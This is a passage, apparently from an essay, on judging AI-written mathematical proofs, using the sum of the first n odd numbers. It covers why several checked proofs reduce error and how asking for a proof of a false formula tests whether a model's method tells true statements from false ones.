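- Each odd number 2k − 1 equals k² − (k − 1)². In the sum, everything cancels except n².
- The odd numbers from 1 to 2n − 1 are evenly spaced, so their average is n. There are n of them, so they add up to n · n.

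All three proofs are in textbooks, so their variety does not show that the models worked independently. But a reader who checks one proof can accept the theorem without trusting any model. The other proofs guard against a mistake in that check. If one in 100 proofs that the reader accepts has a hidden gap, and gaps in different proofs are unrelated, two accepted proofs will both have gaps in only one of 10,000 cases. More proofs do not help if they all prove the wrong statement, which can happen when someone translates a problem into formal language incorrectly.

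The definition of knowledge needs an adjustment here, because a theorem could not have been false. A tester can instead check whether the model's method distinguishes true statements from similar false ones, for example by asking for a proof that the first n odd numbers add up to 3n − 2. This formula is right for n = 1 and n = 2, but for n = 3 it gives 7 instead of 9. A model that finds the counterexample has passed the test, at least in this case. If it writes a confident proof of the false formula instead, its agreement with other models about the true formula, n², is weak evidence. Its proof of the true formula can still be valid, and a reader who checks that proof will know the theorem even if the model does not.
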